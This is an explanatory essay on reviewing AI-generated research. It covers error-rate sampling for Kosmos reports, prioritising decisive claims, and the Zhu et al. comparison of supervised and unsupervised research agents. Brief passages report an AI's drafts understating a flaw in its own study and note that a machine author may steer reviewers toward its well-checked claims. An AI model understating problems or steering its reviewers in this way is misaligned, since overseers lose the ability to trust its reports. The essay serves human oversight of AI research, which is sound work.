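In the Kosmos reports, 20.6% of the statements did not hold up. At that rate, a reviewer who checks ten statements has a 90% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.794¹⁰). If only 2% of the statements are wrong, the chance is 18%, so the reviewer should expect to find none.

If reviewers check a sample of *n* results and find no errors, they can also be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. The table gives slightly more exact limits.

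| Checks without an error | The error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 150 | 2% |

Ten checks that find no errors therefore can't rule out that a report is as unreliable as those from Kosmos. If each check catches only half of the errors, a reviewer needs twice as many checks to establish the same upper limit on the error rate.

A short list of claims needs somewhat less work, because each check leaves fewer claims that could be wrong. Checking 64 of the 102 Kosmos statements and finding no errors would suggest that at most two of the 102 are wrong. At 20 minutes each, those checks would take more than 21 hours.

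A more serious weakness is that random sampling gives every claim the same chance of being checked, however much the conclusion depends on it. If a conclusion depends on one claim out of 102, ten random checks will miss that claim about 90% of the time (92 ÷ 102). Random checks help a laboratory judge how reliable a system is in general, but they are a poor way to decide whether to believe a particular conclusion.

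### An order of work

Suppose the conclusion depends on five of the 102 claims, each with a 20.6% chance of being wrong, and that a check catches any error. Ten random checks will find an error among those five only about 10% of the time. A reviewer who checks the five first will find one 68% of the time (1 − 0.794⁵) and still have five checks left. This suggests the following order:

1. Find the claims that the conclusion depends on. Ask what would have to be true for it to hold, including things the report doesn't mention.
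2. Check those claims first, starting with quick checks that could overturn the conclusion.
3. Let automatic checks clear what they can of the rest.
4. Check a random sample of what remains.

In the GX7 example, the conclusion depends on an unstated claim that GX7 was not simply the best of many genes tested. A reviewer can search the log in minutes, find the 165 other tests, and ask for a second study without reading any of the cited papers. If the log had shown only one test, the next step would be to rerun the analysis with the 56 excluded patients who died early and see whether the association holds.

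When reviewers find an error in the random sample, they should ask what caused it. A wrong citation may be an isolated slip, but a mislabelled column could also affect the claims that the conclusion depends on.

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a workflow with a similar division of labour. AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out social science studies on four datasets. In the supervised version, a person had to approve the research question, then the method for separating cause from correlation before seeing the final estimates, and finally publication. Fixed code prepared the data and ran the statistics. In the unsupervised version, the AI wrote that code and nobody intervened. Three experts found critical failures in 16 of 100 supervised runs and 72 of 100 unsupervised ones.

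The 16% figure makes the supervised version look better than it was, because Zhu and colleagues counted a refusal to publish as a success. In 35 of the 100 supervised runs, the method could not credibly identify a cause. A reviewer should stop a bad study, but stopping it doesn't produce a good one. A refusal could also have revealed which version the experts were grading, which they weren't supposed to know.

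A follow-up with 20 runs for each combination separated the effect of human approval from that of fixed code:

| | Failures with human approval | Failures without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data and statistics | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

Overall, 11 of 40 runs failed with fixed code and 23 of 40 failed without it, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. With human approval, 13 of 40 runs failed, compared with 21 of 40 without it, a difference that could be chance. So despite the paper's title, this follow-up offers stronger evidence for moving routine computation from the language model to fixed code than for adding human approval. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how long the approvals took, so their results can't show whether they were a good use of time.

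### Where the order can fail

Choosing the decisive claims takes expertise. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026) reviewed the skills researchers need when they use AI and found that the most common was assessing its output with knowledge of the field. An AI reviewer may not be able to replace that expertise. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers named the flaws that experts considered most damning but listed them among many minor ones, and the agent gave them all similar weight. A person with the same list would still have to work out which flaws mattered.

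Choosing which claims to check helps even when the reviewer chooses imperfectly. If a reviewer recognises each of the five decisive claims only 60% of the time and checks the ones they recognise, the chance of finding an error among the five is about 48%. The chance would be 68% if they recognised all five, and 10% if they checked claims at random.

Authors can also steer a reviewer's attention. If a report comes with a list of its key claims, the author, human or machine, may have checked those carefully and neglected the rest. A reviewer can guard against this by writing a list before seeing the author's, then looking more closely at any claim that appears on only one of them. The random sample also gives some protection if the reviewer draws it after the report is final. If one in five of the unlisted claims is wrong, five random checks of those claims will find at least one error 67%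 of the time. Sampling claims can't reveal what the report leaves out, so the reviewer also needs the run record.

Automatic checks cover only part of the work. Of 100 results, the provenance checker described earlier would clear about 23, two of them wrongly, and leave 77 for other checks.

One of Zhu and colleagues' cases shows that a person can still be needed to judge a study when its calculations are correct. An AI system tried to estimate whether a Chinese health insurance scheme for rural areas had affected inflammation, a marker of poor health, by comparing rural residents with urban ones. The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without the scheme. A check using fixed code showed that their trends already differed before the scheme began. The AI's early drafts reported the problem but understated it, and a person eventually refused to approve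 the study.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, found that agents can often produce research before a field has a reliable way to judge it. Reviewers therefore usually can't count on an automatic check for interpretations. Interpretations were also the least reliable statements in the Kosmos reports, so reviewers should check them by hand and sample them more heavily than other claims.

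### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who forms a view before seeing the AI's answer has something to compare it with. O'Brien and colleagues report that a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues found people overrelied on an AI less often when they had to engage with the task before seeing its answer, though this took extra effort.

Later experiments suggest that answering before seeing the AI's answer gives reviewers only limited protection against its errors. The crowd workers in Schemmer's study, the dermatologists in Küper's and the freelancers in Recchia's all answered first. The crowd workers still changed some right answers to wrong ones, and the freelancers still became more confident in GPT-4's errors. The dermatologists, however, seldom switched when the AI correctly disagreed with them, perhaps because people tend to defend an answer they have committed to. Because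 everyone answered first, these experiments can't show whether doing so helped or hurt.

Relying less on AI does not always improve reviewers' decisions. When the AI is usually right, having reviewers answer before they see its answer helps only if they accept enough fewer wrong answers to make up for the right ones they reject.

Thinking before using AI also doesn't always improve the work. Sankaran and Banerjee describe a field experiment by Farach and colleagues with 388 employees of a large retailer. Some employees discussed a task in pairs, then had an AI draft a document from the transcript. Their documents scored about 5 points lower on a 22-point scale. Differences in when sessions took place and who dropped out may explain part of the gap. The task was also to produce a document, so the result may not apply to judging one.

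A reviewer who has no first answer can still write down which method they would use, which controls they would want and what result would count against the conclusion. For GX7, they might make a note to find out how many genes the system tested and how it handled early deaths. The note takes a few minutes and gives the reviewer a starting list of decisive claims that doesn't depend on the AI's account. Zhu and colleagues' workflow included a similar step, the approval of methods, but they didn't test it separately.

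### Losing the skill to check

Scientists who leave more of the work to AI may become worse at spotting its mistakes. The studies here report worries and indirect signs of this, but none measured it. In the Sapio survey, 47% of scientists feared that AI would reduce learning and career opportunities for people starting out. An associate professor in Gautam and Choi's study doubted that students would know when a piece of information applied. Most of the doctoral students in that study were well advanced, and many had learned to do research before AI tools were widely available, so we can infer little from their behaviour about people who learn with AI from the start.

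O'Brien and colleagues found that researchers with less than about four years of programming experience tended to have more confidence in the AI than in themselves, while more experienced programmers tended to trust themselves more. Yet both groups reported much the same checks. Beginners may therefore be using AI for work they couldn't do alone and whose errors they would struggle to recognise. Because the study compared people at different stages, it can't show that anyone's skill has declined.

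O'Brien and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues. Workers with more confidence in AI reported evaluating its output less critically. This could be a bad habit, or people may trust AI most on easy tasks that need little checking.

To measure a loss of skill, researchers would need to test how well scientists review comparable work without AI, before and after several months of using it, and compare them with a group that had not used it. In the meantime, a laboratory could ask reviewers to check part of the random sample without AI. If that part included some claims that the automatic checks had cleared, the laboratory would also learn how many errors those checks miss.
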